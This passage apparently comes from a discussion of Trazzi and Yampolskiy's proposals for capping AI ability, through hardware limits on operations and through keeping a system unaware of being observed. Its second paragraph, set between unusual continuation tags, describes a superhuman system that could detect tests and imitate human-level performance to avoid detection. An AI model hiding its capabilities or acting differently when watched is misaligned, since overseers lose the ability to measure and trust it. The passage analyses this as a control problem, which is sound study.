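Hardware can set an upper limit on some abilities. The highest estimate for the brain that Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite is $10^{17}$ operations per second. A machine limited to that speed can perform at most $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations in an hour, so it can't check all $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) combinations of 100 switches. But it might find the right combination by a cleverer method. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that an AI with limited hardware could still be superintelligent in quality, since nobody knows whether the brain uses its operations efficiently.

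They also suggest preventing the system from knowing that anyone is observing it. The total variation bound would then constrain the system much more. A system that can't tell a test from real work has to pass for human all the time to avoid detection, so its average results stay at the human level for as long as it keeps up the imitation. But noticing a test is a skill, and a superhuman system may be better at it than the people who design the tests.
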